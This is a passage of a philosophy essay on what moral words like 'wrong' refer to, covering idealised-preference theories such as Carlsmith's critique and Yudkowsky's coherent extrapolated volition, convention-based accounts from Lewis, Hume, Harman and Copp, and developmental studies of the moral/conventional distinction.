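Yudkowsky called part of this problem "distance", meaning the difficulty of explaining an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. If a very long extrapolation would probably lead us to value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we could not grasp now, he thought that a machine should stop people from destroying cheesecake but should not fill our lives with it. That is a sensible precaution for a machine, but it leaves open whether galaxy Joe is right about the puppies.

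### Who chooses the conditions

A blow to the head, a drug and a good argument can all change what a person values. Every version of the account needs a criterion for which changes count, and Carlsmith argues that there is no satisfactory source for one. Suppose a novel that contains no false statements or errors of logic turns most of its readers into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If her idealised self has read the novel, the account implies that egoism is right for her. Assuming that her idealised self hasn't read it avoids this result, but then someone has to decide that the novel is a form of brainwashing.

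We might look for idealising conditions that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Carlsmith's best candidate is full information, because a person who has it has no facts left to learn. But if people can't work out what to want for its own sake from facts alone, learning more facts won't help them settle a conflict between loyalty and fairness. Other common conditions, such as empathy or calm, already favour some values over others. Carlsmith asks, for example, why we should trust what we think when we are calm over what we think when we are worked up.

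Alternatively, each person could choose the conditions. Yudkowsky did this in part, since he wanted to extrapolate people's preferences in the way they would wish. But people can be as torn about how to reflect as about anything else, and they can also be wrong about it. A woman who trusts a method of reflection might learn that it would lead her to stop loving her children, and she could reasonably doubt the method as a result. But if her present trust in the method makes its results correct, she has no grounds for doubt.

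This approach also gives people's desires about their desires an authority that needs defending. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants to be rid of that wish. Most of us hope the second desire will win, but both are desires. Smith had made a similar complaint about theories like Lewis's, which rely on what we desire to desire even when some other desire is stronger.

Letting the idealised person choose the conditions is circular, just as it was circular to use EV_Q_P to choose the method of extrapolation. Requiring only that a process lead to a person who approves of it is too weak. If we brainwashed someone into valuing nothing but paperclips, they would probably approve of the brainwashing, since it had led to more paperclips.

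A philosopher can break the circle by stopping somewhere, for example by defining the good for Joe as whatever ten copies of Joe would want after discussing it for a thousand years. Carlsmith feels that there is then no answer to why it should not be a hundred copies or a billion years. A large but limited amount of thought would be plenty in practice, but this definition is supposed to make the copies' answer true, even though longer discussion might have exposed a mistake in it.

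### The order in which a person hears the arguments

Even if everyone accepted the conditions, one person could arrive at different values by different routes. Suppose Ruth looks after her elderly father and gives some money to a charity that works abroad.

1. Her present values, V1, put her father first, but she suspects that she thinks too little about people far away.
2. She reads a book which argues that suffering matters equally wherever it happens. She moves to V2, on which a stranger's pain matters as much as her father's, though she still owes him special care. V1 approves of this change, because it corrects a fault that she already suspected.
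3. She reads a second book, which argues that special care for relatives is only favouritism. Now that she no longer thinks her father's pain matters more, she finds this persuasive. She moves to V3, on which she should leave him with a paid carer and spend her time wherever it does the most good. V2 approves of this change.

V1 rejects V3. Before she read anything, Ruth would have said she was afraid of becoming a daughter who could leave her father like that.

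Now suppose she reads the book about favouritism first. She finds it repellent, and thinking about why makes her surer that loyalty is central to a decent life. When she comes to the book about distant suffering, she sees it as another attack on loyalty and it doesn't move her. In both cases she has read the same two books and learned the same facts. If she should do whatever she would want after reading both, she should leave her father in one case and stay with him in the other.

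We could exclude V3 by requiring Ruth's present values to approve of the final values as well as each step towards them. But many slaveholders in 1800 would have been appalled by the values of their abolitionist descendants, so this rule would let them keep their own. Yudkowsky's answer to Ord, that approval of each step is enough, lets the slaveholders improve but also allows Ruth to reach V3.

### Keeping what agrees

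Yudkowsky used the word "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated wishes are random or unpredictable. He expected that different possible future versions of the same person would make different choices about important matters. He suggested that the machine might survey many ways of starting the extrapolation to see whether one result clearly stood out, rather than follow whichever route it happened to compute. He thought it should act only where the results agree.

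For Ruth, this would mean running the books in every order, and ten books have 3,628,800 orders. We could say that an option is right for her if she favours it after at least a threshold share of the orders. Suppose that she ends up leaving her father in 70% of them and staying with him in the rest. If the threshold is 60%, she should leave, but if it is 90%, neither leaving nor staying is right for her. Somebody has to choose the threshold and the books, and decide whether an order in which she reads the saddest book when she is ill counts as much as the others. Running many orders makes the result depend less on luck, but these choices raise the same questions as any other choice of conditions.

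Someone's possible idealised selves might still agree about a good deal. Carlsmith doubts that many of his would want to eat bricks or torture cats. If almost none of them would, it makes sense to say that torturing cats would be a mistake for him, even though they disagree about much else. Many useful words have vague boundaries. Some people are bald, for example, even though we can't say exactly how few hairs a bald man has. In discussions of coherent extrapolated volition, one commenter imagined a thousand copies of a thoughtful person living together until a large majority of them agreed on a plan for the future. He expected small changes at the start to produce very different plans, but he thought that one picked at random from these possible plans would be a pretty good outcome, and far better than a world of paperclips.

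Yudkowsky wanted a machine that acts on people's extrapolated wishes to stop and call a programmer, or shut itself down, if those wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate. A theory of what "right" refers to has no such fallback, so its defenders have to say whether ordinary moral claims would still be true in that case. They could say that most of these claims are neither true nor false, or that each is true only relative to a particular way of extrapolating. Smith's account implies that none of them is true. One critic of Yudkowsky objected that "right" should still mean something in a world where a typical person's morality failed to cohere when extrapolated. If idealised preferences only fix the word's reference, it could keep its meaning there and refer to nothing, as "phlogiston" does. But "Slavery is wrong" would not be true in that world, and most people would be more confident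 that slavery is wrong than that any extrapolation converges.

Another commenter suggested that different ways of idealising our values might agree at first and then diverge. He compared the search for idealised values to walking down into a valley that looks smooth from a distance but has many separate hollows at the bottom. Most routes to becoming somewhat wiser and better informed would take us in the same direction, but much wiser beings would end up with different values depending on the route. He proposed extrapolating only a moderate amount. This might work well in practice, but if we stop at a certain point because we like the results there, we are doing what Enoch accused idealisers of doing.

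### Advisers or judges

Carlsmith's last objection is that the account makes people too passive. Suppose that Ruth should do whatever she would do with full information, and that she now has it. If she asks herself what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in exactly her situation, which is to try to do what she should. She can end this loop by choosing, and by hypothesis her choice will be correct, but the theory gives her nothing to base it on. Carlsmith accepts that a version based on desires can escape the loop, because a desire may simply arise. He still thinks the loop reveals a mistaken picture, in which a person is always trying to conform to a better version of herself and never decides anything.

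A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed by the thought that his idealised self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answered that his friend could reject that self. What we would want under certain conditions is one more fact about us, and we have to decide how to respond to it. Carlsmith recommends treating idealised selves as advisers we can trust to different degrees.

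This is good advice, but accepting it means that idealised preferences no longer settle whether a moral statement is true. If Ruth may overrule every possible version of herself, something else has to make it true that she should stay with her father. Carlsmith thinks that people sometimes create their standards by choosing, and that such choices are in a sense infallible. But idealising was meant to avoid the infallibility that crude relativism gives people. A commenter thought "infallible" was the wrong word, since nobody would call his own taste in food infallible. He suggested that at some level it stops making sense to call anything correct. If choices between loyalty and impartiality belong at that level, Ruth's choice can be neither correct nor mistaken.

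Some people think it is sensible to rely on reflection anyway. They reason that if different routes lead to the same values, reflection will find them, and if not, they lose nothing, because no set of values was better than any other. Another of Carlsmith's commenters replied that this is true only for people who don't yet know what they care about. If Ruth is already sure that she should stay with her father, she could lose something that matters to her now by trusting a process that may change her mind.

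In an online exchange in 2026, a critic of idealising subjectivism argued that the theory is circular if the idealised person is wise partly because she has moral knowledge. If she has only facts and good reasoning, he said, nobody has explained why her attitudes should have any moral authority. He suspected that the theory was popular because it let people who had given up moral realism keep talking as if there were a moral truth to find.

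A defender replied that almost everyone already wants to defer to some improved version of themselves. Most people would trust their judgement more after a good night's sleep, for example. He proposed starting with changes that seem safe from nearly any point of view and moving slowly towards riskier ones. A person could also keep a copy of her original self with the power to veto the result. He expected even someone this cautious to end up with very different values. Ruth's copy would probably keep her from V3. But a slaveholder's copy could use the same veto to keep him a slaveholder, unless it too was willing to listen to arguments.

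Another participant doubted that the process deserved any special status. Most people say that their moral views should be consistent and that thinking longer improves them. They also say that nobody should torture their families, and they are probably at least as sure of that. A philosopher who lets consistency overrule every other moral conviction has to explain why it comes first. The defender agreed that a person should reject a clever argument for a horrifying conclusion, and said he wanted people to take only the steps towards consistency that they endorsed.

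The same participant guessed that the results of any such process would depend on arbitrary details. He still thought something like coherent extrapolated volition might be a fair plan for powerful machines, because people with different values could all support it. He complained that its defenders often shift from calling it a plan many people could accept to treating its results as the truth about value. A plan that works because enough people accept it is much like a convention.

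## Social convention as the source

The convention account ties "wrong" to the general kind of common rules people already live by, such as driving on the same side of the road, accepting the same money and mostly leaving each other's belongings alone. An anthropologist could learn a society's rules by living there, without having to guess what its people would want after very long reflection. But rules about slavery, theft and promises may not be conventions in the way that driving on the right is.

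### What a convention is

In *Convention* (1969), twenty years before he proposed his theory of value, Lewis set out to explain what a convention is. He borrows Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. Neither man much cares how fast they row as long as they keep time, so each adjusts his stroke to the other's. Lewis calls such situations coordination problems.

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road also face a coordination problem. In each cell of the table, the first number shows how good the result is for driver A, and the second for driver B.

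| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If two drivers approaching each other both keep left, or both keep right, neither could do better by switching alone. Game theorists call such a combination an equilibrium. This game has two, which are equally good for the drivers, so each does best to do what she expects the other to do.

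The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives Lewis's definition clause by clause. A regularity in people's behaviour is a convention in a population if, whenever the situation arises:

1. everyone conforms to it;
2. everyone expects everyone else to conform;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do;
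5. there is another regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would want everyone to follow if at least all but one followed it.

All this must be common knowledge, which means everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

Driving on the right in France fits the definition. A French driver wants to keep right because the other drivers do, and she would want to keep left if they all kept left, as they do in Britain. The last clause of the definition requires a convention to be arbitrary, which excludes eating and sleeping because everyone does them but they have no alternative.

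*Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the standard view in philosophy, though critics have attacked nearly every part of it. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is conventional anyway, so people can follow a convention without knowing of any alternative. If so, people who believe that no decent society could have other moral rules might still be following conventions.

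Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions can concern what people should do as well as what they do. A social circle might have a convention of sending thank-you notes after dinner parties even though few members still send them. Moral rules are more like this convention than like the convention of driving on the right, since people often break moral rules and blame each other for it. Lewis had argued that conventions tend to become norms, because conforming suits each person and others expect and want them to conform. Gilbert replied that a convention could exist among people who never came to see it as a norm.

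### Why promises need something more

Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens on different days. Each would gain from the other's help, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, and both lose their harvests. Suppose they promise to help each other. A farmer gains 3 units of benefit from receiving a day's help and loses 1 by giving it.

| | B keeps his promise | B breaks his promise |
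|---|---|---|
| A keeps his promise | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A breaks his promise | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B keeps his promise, A gets 2 by keeping his own and 3 by breaking it. If B breaks his promise, A gets −1 by keeping his own and 0 by breaking it. So A does better by breaking his promise whatever B does, and the same is true of B. If both act on this reasoning, each gets 0, though each would have got 2 if both had kept their promises. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

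A French driver is more willing to keep right because everyone else does, but a farmer who is sure of his neighbour's help would rather stay at home than keep his promise to help in return. Keeping promises therefore does not meet the fourth clause of Lewis's definition of convention, which requires people to prefer conforming when almost everyone else conforms.

The farmers have more reason to keep their word if they expect to need each other again. Suppose each will never again help the other once he has been let down, and that after each harvest there is a probability *p* that they will share another. A farmer who always keeps his word can expect a total of 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*² + …, or 2/(1 − *p*). If he breaks his word now, he gets 3 and then nothing. He does better by keeping it if *p* is greater than 1/3. The economist Robert Sugden argues that such patterns of reciprocity can be conventions,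 although they don't solve coordination problems. But this reasoning doesn't apply to a stranger whom the farmer will never meet again, or to a breach that nobody can trace to him.

Hume thought that justice, by which he mainly meant respect for property and promises, begins with mutual advantage. I leave you your goods on the understanding that you will leave me mine. We don't need to promise this, and we couldn't have started by promising it, because promising is itself a convention. A person who says "I promise" risks a penalty, mainly the loss of other people's trust, if he doesn't keep his word.

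In a large society, it is harder for a person to see how one theft or lie harms his own interests. Hume argued that we still come to disapprove of injustice, including our own, because we sympathise with its victims even when it doesn't affect us. Parents and politicians then strengthen this feeling. Hume admitted that he had little to say to a "sensible knave" who generally keeps the rules but feels no reluctance to break them secretly when he can profit.

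The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains compliance with social norms by what people expect of one another. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe her view that people prefer to follow a norm on condition that they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it ought to be followed. Suppose that these expectations are in place, and that a farmer who lets down a neighbour who kept his word now loses 2 through guilt and the village's contempt. Breaking his promise then brings him only 1, so he does better to keep it. If he expects the neighbour to cheat, he still does better to cheat too. The norm has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a game with two equilibria, like the drivers' problem, except that one equilibrium is better for both farmers.

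The same mechanism can keep a bad rule going. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* points out that many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. Gentlemen who all disliked duelling could keep fighting duels if each believed the others would despise him for refusing. If slaveholders have a norm of returning one another's runaways, it may benefit all of them, but the slaves comply only because of the whip. If "wrong" refers to a society's rules, we need to know whether the slaves had any part in making them.

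### Rules made by convention and words about convention

Even if convention explains how people came to have moral rules, "wrong" may not refer to those rules. Every word depends on convention in one sense, since English speakers could have used the sound "wrong" for anything. But as Lewis observes, necessary truths are conventional only in how we state them. Truths about geology are conventional only in this way too, since granite would be the same rock if geologists called it something else.

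The rule against killing might have started as an unspoken truce, and "wrong" might still refer to what harms people. It is also possible that moral rules grew out of innate anger and pity, without any bargaining, but that "wrong" refers to whatever rules a society now enforces.

In *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), a draft set of notes, Nick Bostrom suggests that people first learn to predict what will make others angry, and that groups then develop norms by implicit or explicit agreement, with powerful members having more say. He also suggests that a community can take its own usage to determine what its moral words refer to. In his view, a society's moral norms are the rules that would describe its members' reactions to offences if we idealised those reactions slightly, not the rules its members recite. Suppose villagers condemn a man for washing upstream because they wrongly believe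 that soap kills the fish. If they would stop condemning him once they learned the truth, then on this view he has not broken a moral norm.

Bostrom keeps the idealisation short because an accused man can often correct his neighbours' mistakes about fish, but he can't make them reflect for a million years. This version of the convention account therefore has some of the benefits of idealised preferences without needing an idealised self as strange as galaxy Joe. But on this account, slavery isn't wrong in a society whose members would still approve of it after we corrected their simpler mistakes.

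In *Answering Moral Skepticism*, Kagan raises a problem for relativism that would remain even if all societies had the same moral code. They could have had a different code, so relativism makes basic moral principles contingent, whereas many people think such principles hold in every possible world. A relativist could reply that "wrong" refers rigidly to what our actual conventions forbid, so slavery would still have been wrong, in our sense, if our ancestors had agreed to keep it. But Lewis thought that making a term rigid doesn't remove this kind of worry, and his definition of convention makes it worse, because a rule is a convention only if another could have taken its place.

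### Harman's implicit agreement

In *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975; Spanish translation 2015), Gilbert Harman argues that morality arises when a group of people reach an implicit agreement about how to treat one another, and that an important class of moral judgements makes sense only in relation to such an agreement. He compares these judgements to calling a dog large. A dog may be large compared with chihuahuas but not compared with dogs in general, and it is pointless to ask whether it is simply large. He thinks it is equally pointless to ask whether it was simply wrong of someone to do something.

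Harman uses "agreement" to mean an agreement in intentions, which exists when each member of a group intends to follow certain principles on the understanding that the others intend to follow them too. It requires no formal act, and a person agrees for as long as she has the intention. She may be unable to say what she has agreed to, just as the members of an orchestra can recognise a breach of their understanding without being able to state its terms. Harman's explanation of why people would keep such an agreement is that someone who intends to do her part is already motivated to do it.

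His relativism applies only to what he calls inner judgements, such as "She ought to have told him" or "It was wrong of her to lie". An inner judgement implies that the person had a reason to act differently. It also implies that the speaker endorses this reason and expects the audience to endorse it. Harman writes the "ought" in such judgements as a relation between four things:

*Ought (A, D, C, M)*

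A is the person, D is the kind of act, C is the relevant considerations, and M is a set of motivating attitudes. The formula means roughly that D is the course of action that the best reasons support, given C and given that A has attitudes M. Speakers usually don't mention M because they assume that everyone involved shares it. Harman hypothesises that M consists of intentions to keep an agreement.

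Harman's best-known example is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to respect his criminal "family" and despise everyone else. He has been ordered to kill a bank manager, and moral arguments against it would only amuse him. Harman thinks it would be a misuse of language to say that the killer ought not to do it, because this would imply that he has a reason to refrain, and he has none. We may still call him a criminal, hunt him down, and say that the murder would be a terrible thing. Harman even allows us to say that the killer's act is wrong, but not that it is wrong *of him*.

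Harman says the same of Hitler. Saying that it was wrong of Hitler to order the extermination of the Jews sounds too weak, and Harman argues that the size of the crime doesn't explain this. Stalin also killed millions, but someone might believe that he dreaded doing it and went ahead, in anguish, to prevent something worse. On that flattering view, it sounds less odd to say that Stalin ought not to have done it. Harman concludes that the judgement sounds odd in Hitler's case because we assume that our moral reasons could not have moved him.

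The theory has the uncomfortable result that we can't say every slaveholder acted wrongly. Harman imagines a society where everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves, but only because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Their other principles, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own a slave, so we can say that the slaveholders ought to have freed their slaves. In another imagined society, nothing in the masters' agreement counts decisively against slavery, even when they know all the facts. We can call that society unjust and say that slavery there should not exist, but according to Harman we can't say that it was morally wrong of the masters to own slaves.

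Harman doesn't explain what makes it true that the second society is unjust. He says his relativism doesn't cover judgements about institutions, and he leaves open whether some moralities are objectively better than others. "Slavery is wrong" is usually a judgement about an institution, so his theory doesn't explain what "wrong" refers to in the sentence that matters most here.

In *Harman's Moral Relativism*, Loren Lomasky questions Harman's evidence from ordinary language. He imagines a man with brain damage who frightens a child by stroking his hair and who cannot understand or respond to any moral judgement. It is senseless to say that this man ought not to have done it. But if we told Harman's contract killer that he ought to kill Ortcutt because it is his job, he would understand and probably agree. If "You ought to kill him" makes sense, Lomasky argues, then "You ought not to kill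 him" makes sense too, even if it is useless to say it to the killer. It may still be useful to say it about him, for example to a scrupulous friend who wonders whether he should honour his contract. Harman could answer that the killer's "ought" is relative to the family's agreement and ours is not, but that answer assumes the theory he was using these examples to support. Lomasky's explanation is simpler, and it lets us say what most people want to say about slaveholders.

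Harman (1978) later limited his claim about meaning in *What Is Moral Relativism?*, accepting that many people use moral words as if the same demands applied to everybody. He compares them to physicists before Einstein, who spoke of an object's mass as if it did not depend on a frame of reference. We can still call such a physicist's statement correct if it is correct relative to his own frame. Harman proposes that we likewise count a non-relativist's moral judgement as right if it is right relative to the morality she accepts. This proposal does not explain what she was talking about when she made the judgement. *What Is Harman Style Relativism* makes a related complaint, that Harman assigns truth conditions to moral judgements without supplying the necessary semantic theory.

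### Why harming seems worse than not helping

Harman also uses his theory to explain why the duty not to harm seems stronger than the duty to help. Most people think that doctors should help as many patients as they can, but also that a doctor must not cut up one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. This would be strange if morality came only from sympathy, since five deaths are sadder than one.

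According to Harman, our duty not to harm others is stricter than our duty to help them because both duties result from bargaining between people with unequal power and wealth. Everyone would gain from a rule against harming one another, so they can all agree to a strict one. The poor and the weak would also like a strict rule of mutual aid, but the rich and the strong would have to provide most of the help and would get little in return, so they hold out for something weaker. The parties compromise on a strict duty not to harm and a modest duty to help. Harman stresses that he is explaining this feature of our morality, not approving of it.

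Lomasky replies that the rich would have no reason to accept even a modest duty to help. He also repeats Christopher New's objection about a strong, poor man and a weak, rich one. The weak man would be glad of a rule against harm, but the strong man has little to fear and could take what he wanted, so he would lose by agreeing to it. Harman could point out, as Hobbes did in arguing for natural equality, that even a strong man has to sleep and that several weak men can overpower him. But a well-armed class of slaveholders may be safe enough for generations, and then the theory predicts that they will agree to a rule against harming each other and leave the slaves out of it. Many slaveholding societies had rules much like that. The bargaining theory is therefore fairly good at explaining the moral codes people have had, including the bad ones.

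The doctor case has other explanations. Lomasky prefers one based on individual rights, in which each person has his own life to live, and harming him interferes with it but merely failing to help him does not. Mikhail's theory that people apply a rule against deliberate battery would also explain why they condemn the doctor, without appealing to a bargain.

Animals are another difficulty, since nobody can bargain with them. Harman answers that people want their attitudes to be coherent, and it seems arbitrary to avoid cruelty to humans but not to animals. This pressure for coherence is weak, which he thinks explains why our concern for animals is so uncertain. He adds that slaves, unlike animals, can organise and threaten to rebel, which may give their masters a reason to accept a wider agreement. This is believable as history but disturbing as an account of why slavery is wrong, because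 it suggests that what the masters owed the slaves depended partly on how dangerous the slaves were.

### The code a society would have reason to choose

David Copp tried to connect morality to society without letting each society's actual rules determine what is right. In *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), he holds that a moral claim is true only if a suitably justified moral code contains a corresponding rule. A code is justified for a society if rationality would require the society to choose it over any alternative as its shared moral code. Copp thinks societies, like people, have needs. A society needs to maintain its population, to have enough internal harmony for its members to cooperate, and to live peacefully with its neighbours. It has reason to choose the code that would best serve these needs and its values.

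On this view, "Slavery is wrong" can be true of a society whose rules allow slavery. If slavery makes a society violent and unstable, that society would have reason to choose a code that forbids it, whatever its members now accept. Since all societies have similar needs, their justified codes should also be similar. This fits the finding of Curry and colleagues that people in very different places admire the same cooperative behaviour.

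Copp's standard is not strictly a convention, because a code can be justified even if nobody follows it or expects anyone else to. It is closer to an idealised preference with the society as the judge. He has a better reason for idealising than many defenders of idealised preferences, because a society can be mistaken about what will keep it going. But a society's needs may conflict with the interests of some of its people. Suppose that a small desert people can survive only by forcing captives from a weaker tribe to dig its wells, and that the weaker tribe can't retaliate. If the captives don't count as members of the society, it isn't clear that the justified code would forbid this. Copp could count them as members, but then their captors' needs would no longer decide the matter alone, and he would need to explain what entitles the captives to be counted.

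### Goodness as what people tell each other to value

*Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), a forum post by John Wentworth, argues that our shared concept of goodness consists, in practice, of whatever messages people spread about what others should value. Wentworth says he learned about goodness from parents, teachers, religious figures, books and films, not by examining his own desires. These sources taught him that it is good to share, to follow rules and not to steal. He calls goodness a "memetic egregore", roughly a body of ideas that passes from person to person and that no individual controls.

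These messages have various sources. Some, such as a rule against stealing, help people trust each other, which benefits nearly everyone. Others come from disgust or politics, and some seem designed to make children easier to manage.

Wentworth denies that goodness in this sense is the same as what people value. He thinks that people's values show in what they yearn for when they imagine it, a feeling he calls "yumminess". People have little control over this feeling, so messages about what to value often fail to change it. In many places, for example, people have taught that men should not be attracted to men. Gay men who accepted the teaching were still attracted to men, but they also felt ashamed. Wentworth also warns against ignoring goodness and doing what feels good at the moment. He imagines a man, Albert, who tries this and ends up friendless, broke or in prison, because many of the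 rules he ignored would have helped him get what he wanted in the long run.

One commenter objected that Wentworth had overlooked norms that people have made their own. A twelve-year-old girl may roll her eyes when her parents praise kindness but sincerely love a style of dress she copied from older teenagers. Wentworth accepted that a copied desire becomes part of a person's values once it produces the yearning by itself. Another commenter said he was committed to helping sick friends but felt no yearning at the thought of delivering their groceries. He thought Wentworth was using "values" to mean something closer to desires. Both objections suggest that goodness and values differ less than the post implies, but the example of the gay man shows that they can differ.

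The claim about "goodness" is harder to defend as a theory of reference. We also learned the word "water" from our parents, but it doesn't refer to what they told us about water. A mother who says that it is good to share is recommending sharing, not reporting that people recommend it. If "good" meant "what people say one should value", the first people to spread the message would have had nothing to report. If "good" referred to the content of the messages, a reformer who called the messages mistaken would have to be wrong. Wentworth may still be right that social messages explain most of our beliefs about what is good.

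### Belonging to many groups

A Catholic nurse who belongs to a trade union lives under the rules of a church, a profession, a union, a family and a country. If "wrong" refers to the rules of the speaker's group, it isn't clear which rules she means when she says it would be wrong to join a strike. Her union may require her to strike while her profession requires her to stay with her patients.

Harman accepts that people usually have more than one morality. His example is Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother although the king has forbidden it. If she accepts both her family's morality and her city's, it may be true relative to her family's that she ought to bury him and true relative to her city's that she ought not to, without contradiction. A simple moral judgement is relative to a morality that the speaker takes herself to share with her audience and with the person she is judging.

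This reply works well enough for people talking about Antigone, but it doesn't help her, because she already knows what each morality demands and still wants to know what she ought to do. Her position differs from that of a man who learns that he is tall for a man and short for a basketball player, since he has nothing further to find out about whether he is tall.

Harman's theory of practical reasoning suggests a further answer. Antigone can revise her intentions so that they fit together better, while changing them as little as possible and taking account of her other desires. In this way she can work out what she has most reason to do, given everything she cares about. But once her own reasoning decides the matter, the standard looks more like an idealised preference of hers and is no longer one that any group has settled on.

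Sometimes the groups have already settled which norm takes priority. Bostrom notes that professions can have special norms in addition to those that apply to everyone, and a country's rules may specify which professional duties override a call to strike. The nurse is then subject to one set of norms with several levels. This works only if the wider group has a rule for the conflict and she accepts its authority. Antigone does not meet the second condition, because she denies that the king has any authority over burials.

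The same problem makes it unclear who counts as an outsider. Harman's killer probably drives on the right, pays for his coffee and expects the correct change. He shares many understandings with the rest of society, even if none of them forbids him to kill a bank manager. Harman also allows for a morality with a single member, such as a pacifist who thinks it would be wrong of him to fight but doesn't say this of anyone else. People can therefore accept only part of an agreement, and whether we can say that a slaveholder ought to have freed his slaves may depend on how much of our agreement he accepted.

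### Hitting and wearing pyjamas to school

Children seem to distinguish moral rules from conventions at a very young age. The psychologist Elliot Turiel developed a test for this in the 1970s and 1980s. An interviewer describes someone breaking a rule, for instance by hitting another child or wearing pyjamas to school. The child then says how bad the act is, whether it would be all right if the teacher allowed it, and whether it would be all right somewhere with a different rule. In one interview Turiel reported, a five-year-old boy said that a school could let its pupils take their clothes off if that was its rule, but that it couldn't let them hit each other, because that would make people unhappy.

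Judith Smetana tested even younger children in *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981). She showed 44 children, aged from about two and a half to nearly five, pictures of ten kinds of misbehaviour at nursery school. Some were moral offences, such as hitting or taking another child's apple, and others broke school rules, such as not sitting in the right place at story time. The children judged the moral offences more serious and more deserving of punishment. They were also less likely to say that a moral offence would be acceptable elsewhere.

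Larry Nucci put a similar question to Amish teenagers, whose religion forbids work on Sundays. All of them said that working on Sunday would not be wrong if God had made no rule against it. More than 80% said that hitting people would still be wrong if God had made no rule about that.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that "wrong" means "against the rules". If the boy had meant that, he would have had to accept hitting at a school that allowed it. The results are less of a problem for the claim that conventions only fix what the word refers to. If the boy's "wrong" rigidly refers to the rules he grew up with, he can use it to condemn hitting at any school, whatever its rules. But then undressing at the other school should also be wrong, and he said it would be fine. Defenders of the convention account have to explain why he treats the two rules differently.

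Later experiments showed that the line between moral and conventional rules is less clear than it first seemed. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), Shaun Nichols told people about a dinner guest who snorts and spits into his glass of water before drinking from it. Spitting in one's own glass hurts nobody and only breaks a rule of table manners. But people judged it more serious than an ordinary breach of etiquette, and they were less willing to say it would be fine if the host allowed it. Adults who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide. Nichols concluded that people treat a rule as independent of authority when it forbids something that already upsets them. If so, the children's responses to hitting may reflect their feelings more than a grasp of moral facts.

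Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged the distinction between moral and conventional rules in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They pointed out that researchers had mostly asked about harms that children might do to each other in a playground. In an internet survey, they asked adults about other kinds of harm. About half the participants said it was acceptable for a ship's officer to whip a drunken sailor 300 years ago, when this was common practice, but fewer than one in ten said so about a recent case. More than half accepted the physical abuse of recruits in military training if the authorities allowed it, compared with about one in ten if the authorities had forbidden it. So people sometimes think that rules or customs can make a serious harm acceptable.

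Paulo Sousa, Colin Holbrook and Jared Piazza repeated part of the survey for *The Morality of Harm* (2009) and asked participants to explain their answers. They argued in reply that people do treat a harm as wrong regardless of authority when they regard it as unjust or as a violation of someone's rights. A participant who accepts harsh training, for example, may think that the recruits volunteered for it. This interpretation is reasonable, but it means that harm alone is not enough to identify a moral offence. We first have to know which harms people consider unjust, and a convention theorist may say that people learn this from their society.

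The examples of the drivers and the farmers suggest a better defence of the convention account. A school loses nothing by changing its rule about clothes, because any such rule will do if most people follow it, but allowing hitting leaves pupils worse off, just as farmers are worse off where nobody keeps promises. Children could notice this difference even if both rules came from agreement. Harman's theory can allow for it, because an agreement in intentions need not be arbitrary, and he deliberately says nothing about how moral agreements differ from those about traffic or etiquette. But on Lewis's definition, a rule with no workable alternative is not a convention. If the rule against hitting has no workable alternative, the boy may have been objecting to the harm that hitting does, and agreement may only be how people prevent that harm.

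## Whether people with different standards can disagree

Suppose an abolitionist lives in a society whose rules forbid slavery, and a slaveholder lives in one whose rules allow it. The abolitionist says "Slavery is wrong" and the slaveholder says "Slavery is not wrong". If each speaker's "wrong" refers to the rules of the speaker's own society, both statements are true. The abolitionist could accept the slaveholder's statement without changing her mind, so it is hard to see what they disagree about.

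Dreier compares two conversations. If he says "I do not live in Colorado" and Alastair says "I live in Colorado", they don't disagree, because each is talking about himself. If he says that withdrawing from Iraq is not wrong and Alastair says that it is, they do disagree. Dreier treats this disagreement as data, and indexical relativism seems to conflict with it, since it implies that they don't disagree in the second conversation either.

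People's idealised preferences and ways of judging may differ as much as their societies' rules do, so the objection is a problem for all three accounts. Its best-known version, however, was originally aimed at a realist theory.

### Boyd's causal account and Moral Twin Earth

Boyd thought that moral words refer to natural properties much as "water" refers to H2O, so nobody could discover what goodness is just by thinking about what the word means. Väyrynen quotes Boyd's 1988 formula in *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth*. Roughly, a word refers to a property if causal mechanisms tend, over time, to make what people say with the word approximately true of that property. People who drank, boiled and froze water kept correcting their beliefs about it, so their word referred to water even while they were wrong about its composition. Boyd thought that facts about human well-being had corrected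 people's use of moral words in a similar way.

History seems to include counterexamples. In the sixteenth century many people believed in the divine right of kings, and perhaps the well-being of kings and aristocrats shaped their talk of rights. Eklund (2012), in *Alternative Normative Concepts*, notes that Boyd replied by conjecturing that human well-being in general ultimately shaped this talk. Even if Boyd was right about our history, people elsewhere could have had a different history.

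The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons described such people in the early 1990s. Moral Twin Earth is almost exactly like Earth, except that its inhabitants may feel guilt more strongly than we do and sympathy less. Horgan and Timmons argue as follows:

1. On Earth, a consequentialist property, such as producing the most happiness, causally regulates how people use "good". On Moral Twin Earth, a deontological property does so, such as following a principle that one could will everybody to follow.
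2. The word has the same role on both planets. People use it when they reason about one another's well-being, they usually act on their judgements about what is "good", and they treat those judgements as especially important.
3. If Boyd's account is correct, "good" refers to different properties on the two planets.
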